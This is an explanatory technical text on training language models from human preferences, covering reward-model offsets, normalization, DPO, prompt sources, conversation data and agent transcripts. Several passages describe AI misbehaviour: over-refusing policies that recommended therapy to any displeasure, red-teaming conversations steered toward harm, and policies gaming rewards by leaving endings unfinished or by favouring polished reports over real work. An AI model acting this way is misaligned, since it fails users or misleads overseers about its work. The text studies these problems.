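Both reward models score the better completion 1 point higher on prompt A and 2 points higher on prompt B. They predict the labeler's choices with the same probabilities, 0.73 and 0.88, and have the same total loss, 0.31 + 0.13 = 0.44. But the first model scores the worse answer about Australia above the better proof, while the second scores the better proof highest of all. The comparisons don't determine each prompt's offset, so in a trained network the offsets come from the random starting values and from whatever the network carries over from one prompt to another.

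Comparisons of Atari clips left much less of the reward undetermined, because the clips usually began in different situations. A comparison could link an early level with a later one. A chain of such comparisons can connect every situation the agent meets, and then only one constant remains undetermined for clips of equal length. In text, no comparison links one prompt to another. A policy that writes completions doesn't need these links because it doesn't choose its prompts, whereas a game agent's actions determine which situation it reaches next, and it has to learn whether getting there is worthwhile.

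The offsets can still distort comparisons of scores across prompts. Stiennon and colleagues had excluded human-written summaries that were too short or too long, and later used their reward model to check that these were worse. The excluded summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average than the retained ones, which the researchers converted to being about 1.6 times less likely to win a comparison. But the two groups summarize different posts, so this conversion is valid only if the average offset is about the same for both sets of posts.

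Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to completions without a proper ending, which carries a similar risk. If a prompt's offset is so low that ordinary completions score around −2, the policy gets a higher reward on that prompt by failing to end the sentence. The comparisons do not prevent such an offset. How often this happened is unknown, but the trained policies evidently learned to write readable text.

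### Why the offset leaves the best policy unchanged

In the formula for the optimal policy, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both ρ(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β} and the normalizing term Z(x) by e^{f(x)/β}, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\rho(y|x)\, e^{(r(x,y) + f(x))/\beta}}{e^{f(x)/\beta}\, Z(x)} = \frac{\rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} = \pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x)$$

The two reward models in the example therefore have the same optimal policy, but large offsets make it harder to find by sampling. The simplest policy gradient algorithm samples a completion and changes each parameter in proportion to the reward times the derivative of the completion's log-probability.

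Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and currently writes each of two completions with probability 0.5. Raising θ makes the first more likely. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 0.5 for the first completion and −0.5 for the second. The updates below leave out the KL penalty.

| Rewards for the two completions | Update after sampling the first | Update after sampling the second | Average update |
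|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 12 and 11 (offset of 10 added) | +6.0 | −5.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 (average subtracted) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average update is the same in every row. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivatives average to zero and an offset has no effect on the average update. In any single sample, though, the offset can outweigh the difference that matters. The updates deviate from their average by 0.75 in the first row and 5.75 in the second. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, the algorithm needs about 59 times as many samples to estimate the average update equally well in the second row.

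Subtracting the prompt's average reward removes the offset and everything else its completions have in common. In this small example it removes all the noise, but with more than two completions some always remains. In PPO, the value function learns the expected reward for each prompt, including the offset. GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of completions, so the offset cancels exactly and immediately. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes GRPO as simpler to run and competitive in performance.

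### What normalization fixes

Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model repeatedly while the policy was learning, so they normalized its scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to keep the scale consistent. The scale matters because training subtracts a KL penalty, weighted by β, from the reward. If every score doubles while β stays at 0.05, the optimal policy is the one that the original scores would give with β = 0.025.

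Normalization shifts and scales every score in the dataset by the same amounts, so it cannot remove a separate offset for each prompt. In the example, the four scores average 0.5 under the first reward model and 2.0 under the second. After subtracting these means, the first model's scores are 1.5 and 0.5 for the completions to prompt A and 0 and −2.0 for those to prompt B. The second model's scores are 0 and −1.0 for prompt A and 1.5 and −0.5 for prompt B. The first model still scores the completions to prompt A higher on average, while the second scores those to prompt B higher.

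Setting the variance to 1 can let the offsets influence training. Offsets that vary widely across prompts increase the standard deviation of the scores, and dividing by it shrinks the differences between completions to the same prompt. The KL penalty is then larger relative to those differences. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 1.27 under the first reward model and 0.94 under the second. After division, the two answers about Australia differ by 0.78 under the first and 1.07 under the second, although the labeler's choices were identical.

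Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0, but didn't rescale them. A gap of 1 therefore still means a predicted 73% chance that the higher-scoring summary wins. A positive score doesn't mean that a summary is better than the reference summary of the same post, because the average is over all posts. Subtracting the score of each post's own reference summary would have canceled any offset shared by that post's summaries, so a positive score would have had that meaning.

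### Asking people to compare answers to different prompts

The offsets remain unknown only because labelers never compare completions across prompts, and researchers could ask them to. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) did so in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, using Reddit posts with their summaries and chatbot requests from a dataset that Anthropic released. From each item, which had a prompt and two responses, they picked one response at random. They then paired the prompt and response with those from another item and asked annotators which response better answered its own prompt, or whether the two were equal.

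ChatGPT supplied most of the answers, about 50,000 across this format and ordinary same-prompt comparisons. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge another 2,000 comparisons, with two annotators per comparison.

| Agreement between two people | Same prompt | Different prompts |
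|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69% | 62% |
| Responses to chatbot requests | 70.1% | 68.8% |

People could evidently answer the unusual question, though agreement was somewhat lower on summaries, possibly because an annotator has to understand two posts instead of one.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts often contain information that same-prompt comparisons miss. Bansal and colleagues found that annotators picked a winner in 71% of cross-prompt pairs in which both responses had won their earlier same-prompt comparison, or both had lost. In one pair, both had lost. The first response was to a person asking why a dog without fleas keeps scratching. It suggested that the cause was dry skin and recommended a bath, and it had lost to a response that recommended a vet. The second was to a request for a chili recipe. It claimed to have no cooking experience and, in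 the same sentence, to have been programmed to answer questions about cooking. The annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

When annotators compared a response that had won earlier with one that had lost, they failed to prefer the earlier winner in 48% of cases. They preferred the earlier loser in 19% and called the two equal in 28%. Bansal and colleagues were surprised and concluded that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. At least some of these cases would have a simpler explanation, since a poor response can win a same-prompt comparison against a worse one. In the table of scores above, the first reward model scores the rejected answer about Australia higher than the chosen proof, and a labeler with stable preferences could rank them the same way.

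It is less clear what the answers measure. A labeler who compares a correct answer about the capital of Australia with a partly flawed proof of a hard theorem needs a standard that covers both. Judging how well each response serves the person who asked favors the answer about the capital, while judging how close each comes to the best response one could expect might favor the proof. These standards imply different offsets, and asking which response better answers its prompt doesn't specify which standard to use. Bansal and colleagues give a harder case, in which one prompt asks how to cook fried rice and the other how to steal a neighbor's wifi. A good response to the first is helpful and a good response to the second avoids harm, so the labeler has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. They suggest restricting such comparisons to similar prompts.

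With a clear standard, developers could use the offsets to find prompts on which a model does badly. When a policy is trained on the reward, the offsets matter only because they affect noise and how rewards compare with fixed scores, such as the −1 for missing endings.

### Reward models that make little use of the prompt

Same-prompt comparisons also do little to train the reward model to detect whether a completion answers its prompt. Both completions usually come from a language model given the prompt, so both tend to be on topic, and the better one may be recognizable from its text alone. The reward model can then predict many choices correctly by scoring general quality.

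In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models for mathematics depend on the question. These models learn from labels of correct and incorrect solutions instead of people's preferences, so the results don't carry over directly to preference-based reward models. The researchers had a language model write several solutions to each problem and a reward model pick the best one, then repeated the selection with the question deleted from the reward model's input. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four sets of mathematics problems.

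| Solutions per problem | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| 8 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

Without selection, the language model solved 64.4% of the problems. With 16 solutions to choose from, the reward model added 2.1 points when it could read the question and 1.7 when it could not, so most of its benefit came from reading the solutions.

The reward model still used the question when it had one. Pairing a solution with a different problem's question changed the scores more than deleting the question did, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly check consistency. A written solution usually repeats the quantities it uses, so the model can check its steps without the question, while a question with different numbers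 introduces a contradiction. But with the question deleted, a solution that correctly solves the wrong problem would look fine.

Preference-trained reward models can depend on the prompt to detect errors in a completion. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries of posts and reversed the roles of the people in them, so that the person who left, for instance, became the person who was left. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so in 97.2%. A few reversed summaries may sound odd on their own, but the model presumably needs the post to detect most of them.

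More recent work tries to train reward models to attend to the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) treats the numerical representation of a response as the sum of two parts, one that stems from the intention behind the prompt and one that would be the same in any context. An encoder compresses the response into a small number of active features, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the representation of the prompt from them. A response that reflects what the person asked for should make this reconstruction easier than a fluent but generic one would. The aim is to give the first kind of response a higher reward, so that a policy gains less from features that raise the reward regardless of the prompt.

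### Training the policy directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] as the score of a completion. The remaining term of the reward, β log Z(x), is the same for both completions and cancels, so the loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\rho(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\rho(y_r|x)}\right)$$

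A language model can compute every probability in this formula for a given text. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose after some training the log-ratio is 2 for the chosen completion and −3 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the predicted probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47.

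The DPO score can't include an arbitrary offset that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an offset f(x) to the reward raises β log Z(x) by exactly f(x) and leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the log-ratio doesn't change either. The policy can't raise the log-ratio of every completion to a prompt at once, because their probabilities must sum to 1. DPO therefore avoids the noise that offsets add to reinforcement learning. It also needs only the policy and the reference model, instead of the four networks that Stiennon and colleagues used.

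Some of the earlier ambiguity remains within each pair, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 for the chosen completion and −9 for the rejected one give the same loss as 2 and −3, even though in the first case the policy has become less likely to write the chosen completion than it was before training. The lost probability goes to completions outside the pair, which no labeler has judged. One method, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty to the loss when the probability of the chosen completion falls.

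The cancellation also explains why DPO needs pairs with the same prompt. With two different prompts, the loss would contain the difference between β log Z for one and β log Z for the other, which nobody can compute. To train on their cross-prompt comparisons, Bansal and colleagues changed the formula to use the probability of the prompt and response together. The score of a pair becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}$$

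The second term depends only on the prompt, so it is an offset that cross-prompt comparisons can determine. If the prompts are the same, it cancels and the formula becomes the DPO loss. But the model can fit a cross-prompt comparison by changing how likely it is to write the prompt itself, which doesn't help a chatbot because other people write its prompts.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. For 500 new prompts per dataset, they had ChatGPT compare the model's responses with the dataset's own. Their method beat the dataset's responses more often than DPO did, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 points on chatbot requests. It had trained on twice as many comparisons as DPO because it used both kinds of comparison. When the total was held equal, it still led by 4.2 points on summaries.

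That gain may come from cross-prompt pairs offering more varied contrasts between good and bad responses than two attempts at the same request. An unknown offset can't explain it, since the offset doesn't change the optimal policy. ChatGPT both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so we don't know whether people would see the same improvement.

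## Where prompts come from, from single requests to conversations

A language model needs a prompt, so researchers have to decide where to get prompts. The reward model learns only from prompts whose completions people compared, and the policy then trains on those prompts or similar ones. If no prompt asks for a recipe, the comparisons contain no direct information about what makes a recipe good.

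The earliest experiments took their prompts from existing text. Later ones used requests that people had sent to a language model, and then whole conversations. These later prompts were closer to how people use chatbots, but harder to collect and judge.

### Books and news articles

For the two style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues took excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, or about 25 to 50 words, from a large collection of books. Such excerpts are plentiful, and a labeler can read one in seconds. Almost any continuation is a fair attempt, because a story can continue in many ways. But because book excerpts contain no request, labelers could judge whether a continuation was happy or vivid, but not whether it did what somebody wanted.

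For the summarization tasks, the researchers cut each news article or Reddit post to at most 500 tokens and added "TL;DR:" at the end. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read" and often introduces a summary on the web, so a model trained only to continue text tends to write a summary after it. GPT-2 could therefore attempt the task without having learned to follow instructions.

Cutting long news articles at 500 tokens probably removes little important information, because journalists usually put the main facts first. The same habit makes news a poor test of summarization. Labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the summary from the model trained on 60,000 comparisons for 60% of the news articles, and to the human-written summary for 89%.

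Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts over news mainly because copying works so well on news. But the type of prompt doesn't fully explain how well copying does. Ziegler's labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts. Copying did poorly on Reddit in Stiennon's evaluations, for which the researchers had trained the labelers more closely.

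### Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts whose authors had added their own summaries. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, all comments, and posts from forums the general public would struggle to understand. They also removed follow-ups, whose titles began with words such as "Edit" or "Update", because readers would need the original post to understand them. Finally, they excluded posts on topics such as graphic sex and suicide, and posts longer than 512 tokens. This left 287,790 posts.

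A further filter kept only posts with a human-written summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which reduced the set to 123,169 posts. The researchers wanted to compare the policy's summaries with human ones of similar length, since a longer summary can be preferred just because it covers more. They also noticed that summaries of fewer than 16 tokens were usually poor.

The researchers used the smaller set for supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate the human summaries. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompts, so they used the larger set for it. They held back about 5% of that set for validation and trained for a million episodes, so the policy summarized each remaining post three or four times.

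Dropping long posts avoids missing endings, but the policy then gets no training on long posts. The researchers padded short posts at the beginning, so that the post and the "TL;DR:" label came immediately before the summary.

Despite the 3 million posts, the topics were narrow. About two thirds of the final dataset concerned relationships, and r/relationships alone supplied 54%, while the cooking forum supplied 0.1%. Even so, the trained policies wrote summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the human-written ones, without any training on news. Every prompt asked for a summary, though, so the dataset covered only one task.

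### Requests from labelers and customers

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, to carry out whatever task a person described. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labelers wrote the first prompts because OpenAI's customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which had learned to continue text.

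Labelers wrote some prompts about any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied. For others, they wrote an instruction with several solved examples. An instruction might ask for the sentiment of a tweet and come with five tweets and their answers. The researchers could turn it into five prompts, each showing four solved tweets followed by the other one without its answer. The remaining prompts were based on uses people described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants, one labeler rewrote the applications as vague tasks, and others wrote prompts for those tasks.

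A model trained on this material became available to customers in early 2021, and their requests to it supplied most of the later prompts. The researchers used only requests from the Playground, a web page for trying out models. OpenAI notified customers there that it might train on their prompts, and such consent was harder to get for products built on the models.

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
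|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers written by labelers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Raw customer requests are repetitive because a customer testing a template may submit it dozens of times, each with a different product name at the end. Ouyang and colleagues removed duplicates by looking for prompts with a long shared beginning, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. They also filtered personal information out of the training prompts. No user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data, so the test measured performance on requests from new customers.

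The table shows how labelers classified the customer prompts used for the reward model and gives the median prompt length for each category across the datasets.

| Type of request | Share of prompts | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% | 52 |
| Answering a question from general knowledge | 12.4% | 18 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 |
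| Summarizing | 4.2% | 284 |
| Classifying | 3.5% | 124 |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 |
| Answering a question about a supplied text | 2.6% | 166 |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | 149 |

Summarization, Stiennon's only task, accounts for about one request in 24. Most prompts were short, with a median of 64 tokens in the reward model's training set, but a few ran to about 2,000, the most the model could handle for prompt and completion combined. The researchers report removing prompts longer than 1,000 tokens to leave room for an answer, which is inconsistent with these lengths unless they measured them before filtering.

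A side experiment shows how much the choice of prompts matters. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public datasets, mostly built for tasks such as classification and question answering, with instructions added. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and compared the two models with a third, trained on about 13,000 of their own prompts with answers by labelers. On customer requests, labelers preferred the FLAN model's output to the third model's in 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 model's in 26.8%. None of the three models had gone through reinforcement learning, so it can't explain the gap.

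The likely reason is that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. But the test favored the researchers' own data, because some of that data's prompts came from the same kind of customer as the test prompts, and labelers from the same team wrote its answers. The result supports collecting prompts that resemble the intended use, but it doesn't show that customer prompts are better for every purpose.

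Playground prompts come only from people who experiment with language models, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. The prompts also reflect what users expected the model to do, since people rarely keep making requests that fail. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues also tested on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, and InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 was about the same.

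### From one prompt to a conversation

Labelers can also write a prompt and judge the completions straight away. Developers then have no customer records to clean, and they can steer labelers towards neglected subjects. But labelers have to think up the requests, and they may be wrong about what people ask for.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended this to live conversation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They chose dialogue because it is familiar and people can do almost any text task in it, pasting in a document if necessary. Ziegler and colleagues had already named dialogue as a promising use of human feedback, since its goal is hard to define without the human participant.

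In Bai's interface, the worker wrote a message and received two replies, from the same model or from different ones. The worker picked the more helpful and honest reply and indicated how strongly they preferred it. Only the chosen reply stayed in the conversation, and the worker's next message responded to it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Suppose a worker asks what will grow on a shady balcony. One reply suggests lettuce and the other suggests tomatoes, which need sun, so the worker prefers the lettuce reply. The worker then asks how often to water lettuce, and prefers a reply that says to check the soil over one that gives a fixed schedule. The worker then asks why the leaves taste bitter, and prefers a reply that blames hot weather over one that blames the pot.

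Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the worker's messages, a for each reply the worker picked, and b for each reply the worker turned down. The conversation becomes three training examples:

| Example | Prompt x | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ | a₁ | b₁ |
| 2 | u₁, a₁, u₂ | a₂ | b₂ |
| 3 | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃ | a₃ | b₃ |

The prompt has to include the earlier turns because "it" in u₂ refers to the lettuce in a₁. The reward model takes the whole conversation as input but learns to score only the last reply. In Bai's experiments, the input limit was 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 in the final version, and the policy's replies were limited to 128. Four full-length replies would therefore take up half of the smaller limit, not counting the worker's messages.

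### What unrolling a conversation distorts

Splitting a conversation this way gives talkative workers more influence. A conversation with eight comparisons produces eight training examples, all on the same subject and from the same person, while one that ends after the first reply produces only one. Developers could give each conversation the same total weight, but then a comparison in a long conversation would count for less than an equally careful one in a short conversation.

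The examples also overlap. If example 1 is in the test data and example 2 is in the training data, the training data already shows that a₁ won, because a₁ is part of the second prompt. A developer can prevent this by putting each conversation entirely in one set, much as Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user.

The history in each prompt introduces a less obvious bias. It contains only replies that workers preferred to an alternative, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use continues from its first attempt. If 20% of a model's replies contain a serious error, errors are independent, and workers always avoid an erroneous reply when the other is sound, then both replies are bad in only 4% of pairs. By the third message, 92% of the collected conversations would have an error-free history (0.96²), compared with 64% in ordinary use (0.8²). The policy would therefore get little practice at noticing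 and correcting its own earlier mistakes.

Judging one reply at a time also misses delayed benefits. A clarifying question can look worse than an immediate answer and still lead to a better conversation two turns later. Example 1 records only which reply the worker preferred at that moment. Later comparisons don't correct this, because a₁ is part of the prompt for both completions and any credit for it cancels in the loss. Bai's instructions to workers include a sample reply to a person introducing a new dog to a cat. The reply asks for a description of the pets, and the instructions criticize it for requesting details the assistant doesn't need. The criticism is reasonable for this reply, but it may also make workers wary of useful questions.

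Reinforcement learning had the same limit. Bai and colleagues took prompts from their comparison data and ended each episode after the policy wrote one reply. Training on several turns would require another model to play the human, which they left for later work. They also had a language model write more opening requests after showing it about ten good examples written by people. Of the roughly 506,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, 369,000 came from this model and 137,000 from the comparison data. The policy learned about equally fast from both kinds, so writing prompts was no longer a bottleneck at this stage.

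The reward model predicted workers' choices slightly better on the first turn than on later ones, and its accuracy was nearly constant after that. This suggests it can handle longer histories, but the test conversations came from the same procedure as the training ones, so they had the same unusually good histories.

### Conversations steered towards harm

Bai and colleagues collected a second dataset by red teaming, in which workers deliberately tried to get the model to help with something harmful or to use toxic language. Workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The reward model, however, learned to give the less harmful reply the higher score.

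The conversation history therefore contained the replies that the reward model learned to score lower. Suppose a worker asks for help robbing a bank. One reply refuses, and the other asks which bank. The worker picks the second and starts discussing the building's layout. The reward model correctly learns from this comparison that refusing is better than helping. But in the next prompt, the assistant has already started to help, and the data contains no follow-up to the refusal. It doesn't show what a good assistant would say to someone who insists, or how it might persuade the person to give up the plan.

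Continuing from the worse reply suits the researchers' aim of letting workers explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly, but they came to regard it as a poor way to teach good behavior. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The policy's scores on red-teaming prompts were near the top of the range in the comparison data, so it had little left to gain there, while its scores on requests for help were still in the ordinary range.

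Bai and colleagues attribute this to refusing being easier to learn than being helpful. A policy can score well just by recognizing a harmful request and declining it. Because workers always steered towards harm, the data had few examples of anything better than a flat refusal. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not yet trained a model on conversations steered the other way, so they couldn't tell how much was due to the steering and how much to refusals being easy to learn.

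As an immediate remedy, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future data, they recommend that workers pick the better reply in red-teaming conversations too. The assistant's replies would then improve from turn to turn while the worker kept trying to provoke harmful ones.

That change can confuse workers. In early trials, some made mistakes because they had to provoke harmful behavior and reward harmless behavior at the same time, so the recommendation includes a call for clearer instructions. An interface could also ask which reply is better and then continue from either one, perhaps at random, whichever the worker chooses. The data would then include recoveries from bad replies as well as follow-ups to good ones, though some conversations would feel less natural to the worker.

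### Should the author of a prompt judge the replies?

In Bai's conversations, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the replies, but InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged replies to other people's requests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler may misunderstand what the user wanted. Labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous and could skip a prompt whose task was very unclear. One of the paper's invented but realistic prompts is only "start with where". A labeler would have to guess which completion was useful, even if the person who wrote the prompt might know at once.

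Prompt authors have an advantage even when the request is clear. They don't have to spend time reading the prompt, and they know how much they already understand, what they plan to do with the answer and whether they want two sentences or two pages. In a conversation, they can also ask a follow-up question and discover that the reply wasn't as good as it seemed.

People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so the person who writes a prompt can tell whether an explanation of a medical symptom is clear and reassuring but may not know whether it is true. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, though they could have found the error by clicking. Prompt writers may also avoid subjects they can't judge, so the dataset lacks the specialized questions on which users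 most need reliable answers.

A paid author also has less at stake than a real user. Someone who invents a question about introducing a dog to a cat won't face the consequences of a bad answer. Invented questions can also come from a small group of people. In the first stage of Bai's project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers decided which workers to keep mainly by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. They assumed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also good judges of replies.

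Bai and colleagues did not select workers by the quality of their choices, and a later check gave little support to the theory. Workers and Anthropic researchers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, while labelers and researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project agreed on 77% of comparisons in one subset. The lower figure doesn't prove that Bai's workers judged badly. The researchers were reading other people's conversations, so some disagreements may reflect something the worker knew and they didn't. Choosing between replies in an open conversation may also be harder than choosing between summaries of a post that labeler and researcher can both read.

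The best judge therefore depends on the request. For a wedding toast or a change of tone, the prompt author's satisfaction is most of what matters. For a legal question or a proof, the author mainly helps by saying what they needed, and someone with the relevant knowledge should judge whether the answer is correct. Using both people costs more, and developers then need a rule for cases where the two prefer different replies.

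### Easy and hard prompts

A prompt can be hard for the policy to answer or hard for the labeler to judge, and the two have different effects on the data. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, independently each time. The chance that exactly one of two completions is correct is

$$2p(1-p)$$

If a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that two sampled completions include one right and one wrong answer is 50% when p = 0.5 but only 9.5% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. A developer who wants such pairs would need to sample about five times as many from the very easy or very hard question. The labeler still picks a winner in the other pairs, but the choice reflects tone, length or layout. On a question that the policy nearly always gets wrong, the reward model may mostly learn which kind of wrong answer people find more appealing.

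The same calculation applies to reinforcement learning with GRPO. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0, then with p = 0.95 there is a 66% chance that all eight completions in a group receive the same reward. Subtracting the group's average then leaves zero for every completion, so the group provides no training signal. With p = 0.5, this happens less than 1% of the time. The best prompts for training also change as the policy improves, because a question that once produced both good and bad completions eventually becomes too easy.

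Difficulty for the labeler is never useful in this way. When both completions are equally likely to be correct, a choice by a labeler who is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits of information about which one is correct. A choice by a labeler who is right 60% of the time gives about 0.03 bits, so the developer would need roughly 18 such choices to get the same amount of information.

The most useful prompts are therefore challenging for the policy but easy for a person to check. Requests with explicit constraints often qualify. Bai suggested, for example, that experienced workers ask for a summary with exactly two bullet points, which anyone can verify by counting. In InstructGPT's data, 26.3% of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint unrelated to safety. A dataset of only such prompts would provide little information about advice, explanation or style,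 where quality is harder to verify.

### Transcripts of agents that use tools

A language model can also act as an agent, working on a task in many steps and using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent asked to fix a bug might read several files, edit one, run the tests, edit another and report what it did. The record mixes the model's text with the tools' output, and it isn't obvious which part a labeler should treat as the completion.

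| What labelers compare | Prompt | Completion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reports | The task and all the work so far | The last message | A good report can follow bad work |
| Single actions | The task and everything up to that step | The next command or message | The value of an action may appear only later |
| Whole runs | The task | Everything the agent wrote | One judgment covers many actions |

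Comparing final reports is quick, but two reports have the same prompt only if they follow the same work. If they come from separate runs, the labeler is comparing the runs but sees only the reports. An agent trained on such judgments could gain more from writing a good report than from doing the work well.

An evaluator who compares single actions treats the transcript like one of Bai's conversations, with the tools in place of the person. Both actions have to start from the same situation. A developer can copy a folder of code and try one command on each copy, but can't unsend an email or restore a public website to its earlier state. Christiano and colleagues faced a similar obstacle with Atari games.

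Whole runs of the same task automatically share a prompt, and the labeler can see whether the bug is gone. The mathematics also carries over in part. Let hₜ be everything in the transcript before step t, and aₜ what the agent writes at that step. The probability of a run is the product of the agent's probabilities for its own text and the tools' probabilities for their responses. The tools behave in the same way whether the policy or the reference model is acting, so their part cancels in the log-ratio:

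$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{run})}{\rho(\text{run})} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t|h_t)}{\rho(a_t|h_t)}$$

The KL penalty therefore counts only the text that the agent wrote. The formula for the optimal policy carries over less well, because it assumes that the policy can shift probability towards any completion with a high reward, and an agent can't make a website respond. If one run succeeds because a page loaded and another fails because it didn't, the comparison reflects luck. DPO, which relies on that formula, would then raise the probability of the lucky run's actions even if they were no better than the other run's.

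Reading time is another obstacle. A transcript of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, so a labeler reading 250 words a minute would need two hours to read a pair. Cutting transcripts into short pieces, as Christiano and colleagues did with games, would save time, but a command that looks pointless in a short excerpt may be the one that located the bug. Labelers could instead read a summary of each run, but their judgment would then depend on what the summary left out.

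## Which completions are compared, and when

A comparison needs at least two completions to the same prompt, and the developer decides where they come from. In the Atari experiments, both clips came from the agent in training. A text completion can come from any language model, including an older version of the policy, or from a person. This choice determines which differences labelers see, and so which ones the reward model learns to score. It also matters when the comparisons are collected, because the policy changes during training and what it writes at the end may look little like the completions people compared at the start.

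### Sources of completions

The simplest method is to sample repeatedly from one model. Ziegler and colleagues collected most of their training comparisons this way. The temperature, T, controls how much the samples vary. The software divides the model's raw token scores by T before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes their ratio from 4:1 to 16:1, which raises the first token's probability to 0.94. At a temperature close to 0, the model writes the same completion every time, so there is nothing to compare. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.5 for news summaries and 0.7 for their other tasks.

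Using two models makes the completions more varied, so a labeler is more likely to notice a difference between them. For Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, Meta sampled each pair of chat responses from two variants of the model, with varying temperatures.

A person can also write one of the completions, which can give the reward model an example better than anything the policy can yet write. The Reddit posts came with their authors' own summaries, but most chat requests come without an answer, so someone has to be paid to write one. The advantage of human-written completions also shrinks as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers preferred a supervised model's summaries to the human-written ones in 43% of comparisons, but preferred those of a model a tenth of its size in 61% after it was trained on human feedback. Meta's researchers examined 180 examples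 for Llama 2 and found that the model's answers were often competitive with those written by annotators, which suggested that annotators should spend more of their effort comparing answers and less writing them.

Another source is the best of N samples. Stiennon and colleagues drew N summaries from a supervised model at a temperature of 0.7, scored them with an earlier reward model and kept the one with the highest score. This works like a slightly optimized policy that needs no training. Its KL divergence from the supervised model depends only on N:

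$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and only 5.2 for N = 512, while some of the policies the researchers trained with reinforcement learning reached 14 to 19 nats. Best-of-N samples show early what a reward model favors. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of summary, best-of-N sampling will often select it, and labelers can then mark it down before a policy trains on the mistake.

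### What 65,000 comparisons of summaries contained

Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries, supervised models, best-of-N samples and policies trained with reinforcement learning. They list the number of comparisons for every pairing in their training data. The table groups the counts for the final reward model.

| Completions in the pair | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human summary and supervised model | 21,484 | 33.2% |
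| Human summary and best-of-N sample | 4,470 | 6.9% |
| Human summary and reinforcement learning policy | 2,288 | 3.5% |
| Two samples from the same supervised model | 17,783 | 27.5% |
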